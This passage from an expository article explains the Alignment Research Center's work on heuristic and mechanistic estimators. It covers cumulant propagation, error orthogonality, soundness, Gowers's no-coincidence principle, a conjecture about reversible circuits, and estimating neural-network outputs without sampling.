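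Christiano and colleagues find the obvious repair, replacing any negative estimate of a square with zero, highly unsatisfying because it discards all the information that went into the estimate. Zero is also the lowest possible value, and a square can average zero only if it is always zero. X + Z would then always equal 2Y, which requires a covariance of 1 between X and Z, but the algorithm still estimates that covariance as 0. Rounding also breaks linearity, because the estimates of the separate terms still add up to −1.2. Restoring linearity would require changing some of those estimates, and the repair gives no rule for choosing which.

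Ignoring the arguments that cause the trouble would be no better. Suppose A, B, C and D all have mean 0, A and B have a covariance of 1, and so do C and D. Cumulant propagation estimates the average of ABCD at 1 × 1 = 1, while ignoring the covariances would give 0. Christiano and colleagues regard the two covariances as strong evidence about the product, and fear that an estimator that ignored them might have to ignore almost everything.

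For the three quantities above, a good answer is to choose the distribution with *maximum entropy* among those that fit the known values, which is roughly the one that assumes the least beyond them. The covariance of X and Z is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the average of the square becomes +0.42. This choice amounts to Tao's advanced heuristic, because it treats X and Z as independent after accounting for their common relation to Y.

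The same method works for longer chains. Take five quantities of variance 1 in which each neighbouring pair has a covariance of 0.9, and alternately add and subtract them. Setting the other covariances to zero gives the result a variance of −2.2, and longer chains give still lower values. The maximum entropy guess gives about +1, and a program can calculate it in time proportional to the length of the chain. But Christiano and colleagues did not know how to extend this fast method from chains and other tree-like patterns to arbitrary lists of covariances. They thought a better guess than zero should exist, and wrote that some of their optimism would be called into question if it did not.

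For pairs, the problem is at least limited, because anyone willing to spend more time can track every covariance. For higher-order cumulants, they knew of no solution that avoided an exponential increase in time, and sometimes no maximum entropy distribution exists. In their example, a quantity X has mean 0, variance 1, a fourth cumulant of 100, and third and fifth cumulants of zero. If the sixth cumulant is missing from the list and the algorithm sets it to zero, the average of (100X − X³)² comes out at about −9,000, although a square cannot have a negative average. One can get ever closer to the maximum entropy by adding to a bell curve an ever smaller chance of an ever larger value, but the sixth cumulant then grows without limit, so this procedure never gives a usable guess.

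### Whether an estimator should foresee its own errors

Linearity and respect for proofs still allow many unnatural estimators, so ARC looked for a further property to narrow the choice. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) starts from the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, just as a person who expects to raise an estimate tomorrow should raise it today.

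The running example is the sum Y of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, each digit is treated as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After twenty such proofs, one for each digit, the estimate reaches the true value, 78.

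The first proposed property is *iterated estimation*. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set taken from Π. The property requires that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

The left-hand side is the estimator's prediction, from the smaller set alone, of what its estimate would be with the larger one. This prediction should equal its present estimate. So before an estimator has the proof about √101, it should predict that its revised estimate of the sum will be 90, although the revised estimate will turn out to be 90.5.

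The second is *error orthogonality*. It requires that the error in the estimate of Y given Π have no predictable relation to the estimate of any other quantity X that uses only arguments from Π. In symbols, for any sets Π₁ and Π₂ taken from Π,

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

Suppose a program received a proof of the digit for √101 but left its estimate of the sum at 90. This would be consistent with iterated estimation, because 90 is what one would have predicted, but it would violate error orthogonality, because a high digit would now be a sign that 90 was too low. Adding a suitable multiple of the digit's estimate would improve the estimate of the sum.

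Both properties are modelled on theorems about ordinary conditional expectations, but they are hard to use for an estimator because they concern the program's estimates of its own output. A program could recognise expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and return the required answer without being any better at estimating anything else. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether this trick could work in a program that also has linearity and respect for proofs. Even the simplest equation that follows from either property contains the program's own code, so it does not help determine what the program should return for a simple sum or product.

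They therefore tried an alternative called *accuracy*, which uses the average error over a chosen population of problems rather than the estimator's own estimates of its errors. An estimator is accurate with respect to some predictor if its error, multiplied by the predictor, averages zero. Equivalently, adding a multiple of the predictor to the estimator never reduces the average squared error. For example, if the problems are to estimate 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent random variables with mean 0, the estimator 3b is right on average but not accurate with respect to a, because adding 2a would improve it.

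The first test was the average product of n variables that follow a joint bell curve with mean 0. A theorem from 1918 expresses this average as a sum with one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. Each term is the product of the pairs' covariances. There are three terms for four variables and more than 650 million for 20. An argument can be a sum over a large, well-organised subset of these terms. If two such arguments share terms, adding their results counts the shared terms twice. Combining the results accurately by giving each a suitable weight requires knowing how many terms they share.

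Christiano and colleagues prove that calculating this number is *#P-hard*, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Their proof translates a formula into two arguments. One has a term for each way of making the variables true or false, and the other has a term for each way of satisfying every clause separately. The terms they share correspond to the formula's solutions. The theorem covers only weighted sums of the two arguments, but Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no other efficient way of combining them would be accurate either.

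They also prove that two arguments can be combined approximately by sampling terms from one and checking how many belong to the other. But the time this takes can grow exponentially if the arguments are nearly identical. The difficulty arises even with two arguments in one of the simplest settings.

The second test was the *permanent* of a square table of numbers. Every choice of one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. A 3 × 3 table with ones in the first row and first column and zeros elsewhere has permanent 0, because the only nonzero entries in the second and third rows are both in the first column.

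If we ignore the rules about rows and columns, we can estimate the permanent by cubing the average entry, 5/9, and multiplying by the six possible choices, which gives 1.03. An argument that accounts for the rows lowers this to 0.67, as does one that accounts for the columns. Each correction multiplies the estimate by about 0.65, so a natural way to combine them is to apply both, which gives 0.43. This is closer to the true value than either argument alone, but the method is not accurate in the sense defined above. The weighted sum that meets that definition can give a negative permanent for a table with no negative entries.

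Christiano and colleagues conclude that accuracy is not an adequate substitute for their two original properties. They add that the choice of population is arbitrary, and that an estimator should be able to handle a single expression without assuming it came from a wider collection. They still believe a good estimator should satisfy some exact form of the principle, but they have no version they are happy with.

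### Learning which arguments to trust

The earlier research on logical uncertainty had other aims. In "Reasoning with limited resources and assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements" (2004), Haim Gaifman studied probabilities for a reasoner who cannot work out every logical consequence of what they know. ARC describes much of this work as concerned with coherence, which alone does little to narrow down estimates about twin primes. Coherence requires the probability that x and x + 2 are both prime to be no higher than the probability that x is prime, but many values besides 1/ln²N satisfy this.

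"Logical induction" (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, presents an algorithm that maintains a probability for every statement in a formal language. Each day it receives a proof of some new fact and updates its probabilities. According to ARC, it does so by weighting many competing prediction algorithms, with more weight on those that have predicted well so far.

The twin prime argument alone would not change such a system's estimates, because it proves nothing new. But the system might include a prediction algorithm that multiplies densities and corrects for small primes, and this algorithm would gain weight as the actual counts were proved. The system would then rely on the argument because its predictions had been accurate, without any rule that distinguishes it from the same argument for consecutive numbers.

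ARC's criticism is therefore that logical induction does not serve ARC's purpose, which is to understand what the successful prediction algorithm would be doing. Trusting methods that have worked is still reasonable, and logical induction has the advantage that its algorithm exists, whereas no one has yet found a satisfactory heuristic estimator. The 2022 paper suggests that theories of inductive reasoning may help clarify how to judge a proposed estimator, even though they do not supply one.

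### Whether any estimator has all six properties

The search for a reasonable estimator began in 2022 and had not succeeded by October 2024, when the paper on iterated expectations called finding one an important and difficult open problem.

Eric Neyman had by then found an estimator for Boolean circuits that succeeds where cumulant propagation fails. The algorithm, in his thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), lists the equations and inequalities that its estimates must satisfy to be linear and to respect the proofs it has been given. These constraints also cover versions of the circuit with some inputs fixed. For example, the probability that a circuit outputs 1 must be the average of the probabilities with z₁ fixed at 0 and at 1. The algorithm then uses linear programming to find estimates that satisfy all the constraints.

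Neyman's algorithm satisfies both linearity and respect for proofs, but uninformative arguments can change its estimates, which violates the fourth property. This happens because many sets of numbers usually meet the constraints, and adding an irrelevant constraint can change which set the algorithm selects. Cumulant propagation has a definite default for anything the arguments leave out. That default can contradict a proof, but Neyman's algorithm has no equally natural one.

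The 2022 paper acknowledges that an estimator with all six properties might still not be a good one, so it proposes a separate test. The test uses informal arguments that experts already find convincing and whose conclusions they would be very surprised to see overturned. Each argument should have a formal version that, when given to the estimator, brings its estimate close to the accepted answer and keeps it there even if someone adds arguments designed to mislead it. Because a programmer could store the expected answers in the estimator, ARC planned to keep a large set of test cases private.

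ARC has since also pursued a goal that is easier to measure. On its website, it reports fairly general methods for estimating the averages of random products without sampling, and it judges these methods by whether they can compete with sampling.

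## Patterns without a proof: whether each has a reason

Suppose that number theorists checked primes p beyond some large N and found that p + 2 was composite every time. After enough failures they would rightly stop expecting more twin primes, whatever the heuristic estimate predicted. Christiano and colleagues use this imagined discovery to ask whether there must be an argument that everyone had missed, one that would have changed the estimate if somebody had pointed it out, or whether twin primes could end for no reason.

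Whether every pattern has a reason matters because only further arguments can correct a deductive estimate. If some patterns have no reason, an estimator could incorporate every possible argument and still assign certainty to a false statement.

### Soundness

Suppose an opponent of some statement gives a heuristic estimator any arguments they like, and a supporter then adds any further arguments. The statement's *plausibility* is the lowest probability the opponent can force despite the supporter's reply. Christiano and colleagues call an estimator *sound* if every true statement has a plausibility above zero.

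This is a strong demand for statements about all whole numbers. As in the twin prime estimate, if every n has an independent chance of being an exception, an exception is certain unless those chances shrink quickly as n grows. A sound estimator therefore needs, for every checkable property that holds for all n, an argument that exceptions become extremely unlikely. In the imagined discovery, the usual estimate of the chance that p + 2 is composite is about 1 − 1.32/ln p, which approaches 1 far too slowly. A sound estimator would need an argument that something prevents p and p + 2 from both being prime.

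Christiano and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove an interesting estimator sound. Such a proof would have to rule out the possibility that a property holds for every number by luck, and no known technique can do this for even one statement.

Some estimators are sound for uninteresting reasons. A program that never assigns probability 0 without a disproof is sound because it gives every true statement some chance, and many existing methods for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements work this way. A program that sides with the longest argument it has been given is sound because the supporter can always write more. A program that raises its estimate whenever someone checks more cases is probably sound too, since a true statement always has more cases to check. An estimator could also reserve some probability for structure that nobody has found yet. But it would then be sound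 even if the structure did not exist, and whether it exists is the question. Christiano and colleagues therefore care about soundness only for deductive estimators that are reasonable in other respects.

### How much probability a truth should keep

They also propose a lower limit on how plausible a true statement can be, with the limit depending on the statement's length. If |φ| is the length in bits of a statement φ, in an encoding where no statement's code is the beginning of another's, then the sum of 2^(−|φ|) over all statements is at most 1.

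Suppose the estimator is well calibrated, so that one in a hundred of the statements it puts at 1% are true. Consider the statements φ to which it finally gives a probability below ε × 2^(−|φ|), for some small ε. The expected number of true ones is at most the sum of their probabilities, which is at most ε. If ε is a thousandth, the chance that any of them is true is at most one in a thousand. Christiano and colleagues therefore expect a good estimator to keep the probability of every true statement above ε × 2^(−|φ|) for some small ε, a condition they call *ε-soundness*.

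The argument is itself heuristic because it assumes calibration, which a grand coincidence would violate. But it does show why a fixed limit such as 1% would be unreasonable. A long statement can contain a lot of random detail that nobody should expect to guess in advance.

### Why checking every case explains little

For a statement about a finite object, soundness is automatic because someone can always check every case, but such a proof seems to explain very little. Consider the earlier circuit that reads a number n and outputs 1 if n(n + 1) is even. If n has 20 bits, there are 1,048,576 possible inputs. If each output were a fair coin flip, the chance that all of them are 1 would be 2^(−1,048,576). An exhaustive proof has a step for each input, and each step comes out right for no apparent reason, so the proof still leaves about a million small coincidences unexplained.

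Christiano and colleagues suggest scoring an explanation π of a statement φ by

log Ẽ(φ, π) − |π|

where Ẽ(φ, π) is the probability of φ given the explanation and |π| is the explanation's length. With logarithms to base 2, having no explanation scores −1,048,576 in the example. The exhaustive proof raises the probability to 1, whose logarithm is 0, but it has at least 1,048,576 steps, so the score is no better. The observation that one of two consecutive numbers is always even also raises the probability to 1. Even if it takes 1,000 bits to write out, it scores −1,000.

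The formula resembles how a Bayesian judges a hypothesis, adding the logarithm of its prior probability to the logarithm of the probability it gives the data. Christiano and colleagues don't defend the exact form, because length is only a crude measure of how surprising an explanation is. They use it to state a version of soundness that is also nontrivial for finite statements. For every argument against a true statement, there should be a reply whose length, plus any remaining surprise, is at most the combined length of the statement and the opposing argument, up to a constant.

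### Chebyshev's bias

Whether mathematical patterns have reasons is partly a historical question. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4 slightly more often than remainder 1. *Biases in the Shanks-Renyi Prime Number Race* notes that each remainder accounts for half of all primes in the limit, as one would presume, but remainder 3 is ahead at almost any point where one stops counting.

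The explanation comes from changing what one presumes to be balanced.

1. Number theorists study primes through products that have a factor of the form 1/(1 − t) for each prime. The logarithm of this factor is t + t²/2 + t³/3 + …, so the natural quantity to count is not primes alone. It also includes the squares of primes with weight 1/2, their cubes with weight 1/3, and so on.
2. *Assume* that this weighted count favours neither remainder.
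3. The square of an odd number 2k + 1 is 4k(k + 1) + 1, which always leaves remainder 1. The squares therefore all add to the same side.
4. To balance them, the primes with remainder 3 must outnumber those with remainder 1 by about half the number of odd primes up to √x. Cubes and higher powers are too rare to matter.

| x | Primes up to x with remainder 3 | With remainder 1 | Lead | Predicted lead |
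|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87 | 80 | 7 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 619 | 609 | 10 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 4,808 | 4,783 | 25 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 39,322 | 39,175 | 147 | 84 |

In *Prime Number Races* (2006), Granville and Martin trace the bias to the squares of primes in this way. Christiano and colleagues cite the same argument, but a footnote in their paper gets the direction of the bias wrong. The argument also applies to other divisors. Every odd square leaves remainder 1 on division by 8, so primes with that remainder should be less common than those with remainder 3, 5 or 7. Below one million there are 19,552 of them, while each of the other groups has at least 19,623. The integral of 1/ln t overestimates the number of primes below 10¹⁸ by 22 million. Squares explain most of this excess too, since half the number of primes below 10⁹ is 25 million.

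Other irregularities in the primes are about as large as the bias, so the lead can change. Remainder 1 first goes ahead at 26,861, and John Littlewood proved in 1914 that the lead changes infinitely often. *Sums of two squares are strongly biased towards quadratic residues* (2021) recounts later results, which depend on unproved hypotheses. Stanisław Knapowski and Pál Turán conjectured in 1962 that the proportion of x at which remainder 3 leads tends to 100%. Jerzy Kaczorowski refuted this, assuming a generalization of the Riemann hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak also assumed that the zeros governing the primes have no special relations, and found that remainder 3 leads about 99.6% of the time when each x is weighted by 1/x.

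Chebyshev's bias thus has a convincing reason but no unconditional proof. Christiano and colleagues believe this is typical. They predict that researchers who thoroughly studied any unexplained regularity would very probably find a heuristic explanation within months or years rather than decades. Chebyshev's bias fits this prediction only partly, since they believe nobody recognized the argument from squares until many decades after 1853.

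### A near-integer and the Monster

Some explanations lie much further from the original observation. Gowers discusses the number

e^(π√163) = 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…

Numbers built from e, π and square roots usually have fractional parts that look random, so the chance of being this close to a whole number is of the order of one in a trillion. The reason involves the *j-function*, which is central to the theory of elliptic curves and has the expansion

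j = 1/q + 744 + 196,884q + 21,493,760q² + …

When q = −e^(−π√163), a theorem about the number 163 implies that j is exactly −640,320³. Rearranging the series gives

e^(π√163) = 640,320³ + 744 − 196,884/e^(π√163) + …

The first two terms are whole numbers. The third is about 7.5 × 10⁻¹³, which is the gap in the decimal expansion, and the rest are far smaller.

In 1978 John McKay noticed another coincidence involving the coefficient 196,884, which is 1 more than 196,883, a number from an apparently unrelated field. The Monster is a finite group of symmetries with about 8 × 10⁵³ elements, and 196,883 is the smallest number of dimensions in which it can act nontrivially. One match could be luck, but John Thompson then found that the next coefficient is also a sum of dimensions in which the Monster acts: 21,493,760 = 1 + 196,883 + 21,296,876. John Conway and Simon Norton turned these observations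 into a precise conjecture in 1979, and Richard Borcherds proved it in 1992, using algebraic structures that also appear in string theory.

Famous successes in explaining patterns are a biased sample, because a coincidence that led nowhere would seldom get a name. Christiano and colleagues expect the opposite bias, because they think many researchers would find a completely inexplicable regularity extremely interesting. Neither view is based on a count of what share of observed regularities have explanations, so the historical evidence remains impressionistic.

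### Gowers's no-coincidence principle

Gowers turned this experience into the principle that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. He uses it to explain why mathematicians believe that π is *normal*, meaning that every string of digits appears in it as often as it would in random digits. They are very far from a proof, and nobody has even ruled out that all the digits from some point on are 0s and 1s. Gowers argues that any bias would need a reason, and that almost every reason he can imagine would produce a visible bias within the first million digits. Nobody has found one in the 62.8 trillion digits that computers have calculated.

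He considers the second step weaker, since e^(π√163) shows that a pattern can last for twelve decimal places and then stop. A bias in the digits of π would instead have to start only after trillions of digits, and he finds it very hard to imagine what could cause that.

The principle needs a definition of an outrageous coincidence, because unlikely things happen constantly. The six digits of π starting at the 20th decimal place are 626433. That string has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing there in random digits, but it surprises nobody, whereas 000000 would be surprising. Gowers therefore roughly defines an outrageous coincidence as an event that is very unlikely given one's prior expectations and also has a very simple description. A milder coincidence is the run of six consecutive 9s within the first 800 digits of π. In random digits, a run of six equal digits would appear that early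 less than 1% of the time. Gowers calls it genuinely surprising but not surprising enough to need an explanation.

Gowers calls a description simple, or natural, if it avoids arbitrary constants, a judgement that depends partly on what a mathematician already knows. Jacob Hilton of ARC hopes to use the description's length instead. About 1,000 events can be specified in 10 bits. If each should happen 1% of the time, about ten of them should occur without any reason. Under the principle, an event that takes n bits to specify therefore needs a reason only if its chance is far below 2⁻ⁿ. This is essentially the threshold in ε-soundness.

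Gowers offers no justification for the principle beyond experience, and says that he finds its success rather mysterious.

### A conjecture about reversible circuits

In February 2025 the Alignment Research Center proposed a version precise enough to be true or false, in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns *reversible circuits*, in which every gate can be run backwards, so no two inputs give the same output. A reversible circuit C that turns 3n bits into 3n bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

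Most circuits should not have this property. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If C behaves like a random rearrangement of its inputs, each of them has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that ends in n zeros. The chance that none does is therefore about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10, that is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property anyway. The circuit that flips every bit has it for the obvious reason that it turns final zeros into ones. 2ⁿ grows much faster than the size of an ordinary circuit, so for large n there are far too few ordinary circuits for any to be likely to have P by luck.

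The conjecture is that there is a program V, the verifier, that takes a circuit C and a text π, called the advice, and runs in polynomial time, with these two properties:

- For every C that has P, there is some advice π, of length at most polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The advice is meant to point out the structure that gives C the property. ARC suggests random circuits of n² layers, each with n gates that scramble three bits at a time, but thinks the exact distribution probably doesn't matter.

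The verifier may accept some circuits that lack P, and ARC gives an example in which it must. Suppose that C leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n without any visible structure. The expected number of bad inputs, ignoring the bits that don't matter, is then 1. As with the all-zero hash, the chance that there are none is about 37%. Some circuits of this kind have P by moderate luck alone, and V has to accept them. Knowing that C leaves the first n bits unchanged must therefore be enough for V to accept, even though most circuits with that structure lack P.

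Without this tolerance, the conjecture would imply NP = coNP, a famous and much less plausible claim that Gowers calls extraordinary. Given any circuit D with n inputs and one output, one can build a reversible circuit that takes three n-bit strings x, y and z, leaves all three unchanged if D(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. When z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has P exactly when D never outputs 1. A verifier that accepted only circuits with P would therefore give a short, checkable proof for every circuit D that never outputs 1, and the existence of such proofs is equivalent to NP = coNP.

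The conjecture is also weaker than the philosophical principle. It covers one property of one kind of circuit, and it doesn't require the advice to be an explanation in any ordinary sense. ARC admits that a clever verifier might satisfy it without capturing any structure, and had already rejected earlier versions for such reasons. In one version, the coincidence was a circuit that outputs 1 on every input. A verifier could test for that by trying a few random inputs, without any advice. The property was also unsurprising, because many random circuits are constant.

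Glauber De Bona, a computer scientist, asked whether the 99% clause should cover only random circuits that lack P. Hilton replied that ARC would accept either version, because it expects almost no random circuits to have P. If that expectation were wrong, P would not be an outrageous coincidence, and ARC would have to abandon the conjecture. De Bona then argued in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that, given a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Refuting any of these stronger versions would therefore refute either the original or the assumption.

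There is little direct evidence. Neyman reports that when ARC used a commenter's method to generate small reversible circuits with P, the circuits had very obvious structure. This may simply be because structure is harder to hide in small circuits. The personal notes *refuting NCP* take the view that the principle should hold for many compressible systems, for uninteresting reasons, but not in general. It would be hard to refute the principle with a single example, because a short proof that the circuit has P could itself serve as advice. Neyman points out that someone might still show that every verifier misses some circuit, without identifying which.

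ARC thinks that the conjecture, if true, probably cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out pure luck. It still thinks it is realistic to find a particular verifier that probably works. ARC wants to know whether the conjecture is true because trained neural networks are also surprising, in that they predict their training data far better than random networks would. If the conjecture failed for a substantive reason, ARC says it might lose faith that such networks can be explained and change its research direction.

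### Truths that may have no reason

Gregory Chaitin has argued since the 1970s that some mathematical facts are true for no reason. His main example is the number Ω, the probability that a computer program halts if coin flips determine the program's bits. He proved that a theory whose axioms take N bits to write down can determine at most N bits of Ω plus a constant number more. Determining further bits requires adding roughly as much information in new axioms, so the bits have no explanation simpler than themselves.

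This does not contradict the no-coincidence principle. Christiano and colleagues use Ω to show why ε-soundness has to depend on length. The first k bits of Ω are one of 2ᵏ possible strings, and an estimator can do no better than to give each a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ. The correct string takes about k bits to describe, so its being correct is no more surprising than a particular sequence of coin flips. A counterexample would need both a short description and a tiny probability. An example would be if the first million bits of Ω were all 0.

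Freeman Dyson gave a different kind of example in an essay from the 2006 collection *What We Believe but Cannot Prove*. He believed that reversing the digits of a power of 2 never gives a power of 5. The digits of a large power of 2 look random, and the chance that a d-digit power works is of the order of 10⁻ᵈ, so after a short search the total chance of finding an exception among the remaining powers is tiny. A proof would need some regularity in the digits, and Dyson thought there was none. He concluded that the statement is true only because the odds favour it, and that nobody can prove it.

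Conway argued in "On unsettleable arithmetical problems" (2013) that such statements may be very simple. One of his examples replaces an even number 2k with 3k, and an odd number 4k + 1 or 4k − 1 with 3k + 1 or 3k − 1. Starting from 8, this gives 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34 and so on. Even numbers grow by half and odd ones shrink by about a quarter, so if both are equally common, the numbers grow by about 6% per step on average. The sequence should therefore never return to 8, but Conway suspected that nobody can prove this or prove that it is unprovable.

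Christiano and colleagues largely agree with Conway that unprovable truths are common. They consider a complicated function f that outputs 0 or 1 with no apparent structure, and the claim that for every N above 100, more than 1% of the first N values of f are 1s. If the values behave like coin flips, the claim fails with a probability below 10⁻²⁷. But a proof would need structure in f, and if f has none, the claim is true and unprovable. Christiano and colleagues think mathematicians seldom meet such cases because simple functions usually have structure and because researchers avoid areas where proofs are out of reach.

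Christiano and colleagues' remaining disagreement with Dyson is largely about what counts as a reason. Dyson held that favourable odds are not a reason, whereas they think that if there are infinitely many twin primes, the heuristic count is probably why. Under either meaning of "reason", Dyson's and Conway's statements don't threaten soundness, because nothing surprising happens if they are true. A true statement could threaten it if it were almost impossible according to every heuristic argument.

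### The consistency of set theory

The best candidate Christiano and colleagues know of for a pattern without a reason is the consistency of a strong system of axioms. One such system is ZFC, the axioms of set theory from which most of mathematics can be derived. ZFC is consistent if none of its infinitely many proofs ends in a contradiction. If each proof had some independent chance of reaching one, a contradiction would be almost certain. Christiano and colleagues expect a reasonable estimator to start from this default for any set of axioms. Nearly all mathematicians believe ZFC is consistent, so a sound estimator would need an argument that overturns the default.

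Kurt Gödel proved that ZFC cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. But soundness doesn't require a proof of consistency, only that its plausibility stay above zero. Gödel's method does rule out the stronger requirement that every true statement have plausibility 1, because one can construct a sentence G that is true exactly when its own plausibility is below 1. If G had plausibility 1, it would be false, and its negation would be true with plausibility 0. Otherwise, G is true but has plausibility below 1.

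The same trick does not rule out soundness. Let H be a sentence that is true exactly when its own plausibility is 0. If H were true, the estimator would be unsound. But H can be false and have plausibility 1 if the two sides can keep pushing the estimate up and down forever and the supporter always replies last. Soundness allows this because it does not limit the plausibility of false statements.

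Christiano and colleagues outline two ways to argue for the consistency of ZFC. The first uses the structure of the axioms. ZFC is consistent if all its axioms hold in some collection of sets. Such a collection essentially has to contain the whole numbers and be closed under a few operations, such as taking unions and forming the set of all subsets. Applying these operations repeatedly, starting with the empty set, builds larger and larger collections. If the process reaches a stage called an inaccessible cardinal, all the axioms hold in the resulting collection. ZFC cannot prove that such a stage exists, and Christiano and colleagues say they have no idea whether its existence is heuristically plausible.

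The second argument assumes a form of self-trust, in which an estimator treats the existence of a good argument as grounds for belief even before anyone presents the argument. For each finite set of its axioms, ZFC can prove that the set is consistent, and it can also prove that such a proof exists for every finite set. The estimator could then conclude that every finite set of axioms is almost surely consistent. A contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so ZFC as a whole would almost surely be consistent too.

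A proof system cannot trust itself in this way. Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 showing that a system that can prove "if φ is provable in this system, then φ is true" can already prove φ. Christiano and colleagues see no similar obstacle for an estimator, because its trust would be open to revision and would not commit it to that implication. But they consider both arguments speculative, and think nobody can properly judge them without a much clearer idea of how a deductive estimator would work.

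## The average output of a neural network, estimated without sampling

Until 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) looked for a deductive estimator mainly by listing the properties it should have. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains that it had no benchmark for deciding when a method was good enough. ARC now compares deduction with sampling. Given the same neural network and the same computing time, the deductive estimator has to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does.

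Sampling is a convenient baseline because anyone can run it and statisticians know how large its error tends to be. A method that outperforms it would be useful because some dangerous outputs may occur only once in a billion runs, and a sample will almost never include an output that rare.

So far, ARC's methods have beaten sampling on wide networks with random weights, but sampling came out ahead in a public competition on deeper random networks. The two approaches have barely been compared on trained networks.

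### A network small enough to calculate

A multilayer perceptron (MLP), one of the simplest kinds of neural network, turns one list of numbers into another through several layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple function to it, usually *ReLU*, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with 0. The network's *width* is the number of neurons in a layer, and its *depth* is the number of layers. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them.

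Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1:

a = max(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, 0)

b = max(0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂, 0)

output = max(a − b, 0)

Both a and b average about 0.40, so a − b averages 0, and the average output depends on how much a − b varies. If a and b were independent, a − b would have a variance of 0.68. Treating a − b as a bell curve with that variance gives an average output of 0.33. But a and b have similar weights and usually rise and fall together. Including their covariance reduces the variance to 0.038 and the estimate to 0.077.

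The exact answer is 0.056. The remaining error comes from assuming that a − b follows a bell curve, although it is exactly 0 about 45% of the time, when both neurons are off. For this network, sampling is clearly more accurate than either estimate, because the average of 1,000 random runs would typically be within 0.004 of the exact answer.

Deduction does better in wide networks, where each neuron adds up hundreds of small contributions. The distribution of such a sum is usually close to a bell curve, and higher cumulants can describe the small deviations from it.

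### What counts as mechanistic

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now calls estimates of this kind "mechanistic", where its 2022 paper said "heuristic". The new term has no formal definition, but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by Mike Winer for ARC, gives a working rule, which is never to assume, for any object, that behaviour you haven't seen looks like behaviour you have seen.

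A mechanistic estimator may not rely on sampling at any step. Otherwise, a program could do a little deduction and then sample as usual. If two neurons are correlated in 100 runs, the estimator may not infer that they are correlated in general. It also may not derive a complicated new object from the network, evaluate that object on 100 inputs and treat the mean of those results as the object's true average.

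Winer's example uses the *Liouville function* λ, which is +1 when a number has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 otherwise. For instance, λ(10) = +1 because 10 = 2 × 5, and λ(12) = −1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The problem is to estimate the average of λ over the numbers from 1 to 2³⁰ (about a billion).

Suppose someone evaluates λ at m = 1,000 of these numbers and gets +1 for 520 of them and −1 for 480, so the values sum to 40.

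- The sampling estimate is 1/m × 40 = 0.04, which assumes that the other numbers have the same small surplus of +1s.
- The mechanistic estimate starts by presuming that λ is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and that its values at different numbers are unrelated. The 1,000 known values then say nothing about the rest, which still count as 0 on average. The estimate is 1/2³⁰ × 40, or about 0.00000004.

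The two estimates differ only in the factor in front. Choosing the 1,000 numbers at random doesn't make the second estimate less mechanistic, because the rule restricts only what one may conclude about the other numbers.

If the values of λ behave like independent coin flips, the true average is typically about 2⁻¹⁵, or 0.00003, away from 0, so the mechanistic estimate is off by about that much. An estimate from a sample of 1,000 is typically off by 0.03. But if λ were +1 for almost every number, the mechanistic estimate would still be close to 0, while the true average would be close to 1. Mathematicians have proved that the average tends to 0 but not that the values are independent. ARC claims that if they are not independent, somebody could give an argument that corrects the estimate.

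One existing argument of this kind is that the squares cause a slight imbalance, as in Chebyshev's bias, which pulls the sum of λ up to N towards about −0.68√N. With this argument as advice, the estimate for 2³⁰ changes from 0 to about −0.00002. George Pólya conjectured in 1919 that the sum is never positive after N = 1, but it next becomes positive at N = 906,150,257, which is within the range of the example.

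### The matching sampling principle

The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimator, given a suitable explanation, can always do at least this well compared with sampling. Let M be the architecture of a network, θ its weights and x a random input. Sampling with 1/ε² runs takes 1/ε² times as long as a single run and has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. For ε = 0.01, that means 10,000 runs and an expected squared error of one ten-thousandth of the variance.

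In ARC's first version, every architecture M has an estimator G, and every choice of θ has an explanation π whose length is at most a constant times that of θ. For every ε above 0, the estimator must then meet three conditions:

1. It runs in at most a constant times 1/ε² × the time of one run of the network.
2. Its squared error is no larger than sampling's: (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² × Var[M_θ(x)].
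3. It is mechanistic.

This version fails because π can be just the answer. Someone could calculate the average output once, write it down as the "explanation", and use an estimator that returns it. That would meet the first two conditions without revealing anything about the network.

ARC's repair is to ask many questions about the same network. The network now takes a second input c, called the *context*, and the estimator has to estimate the average over x for a context drawn at random. The explanation may depend on θ but not on c. The second condition becomes

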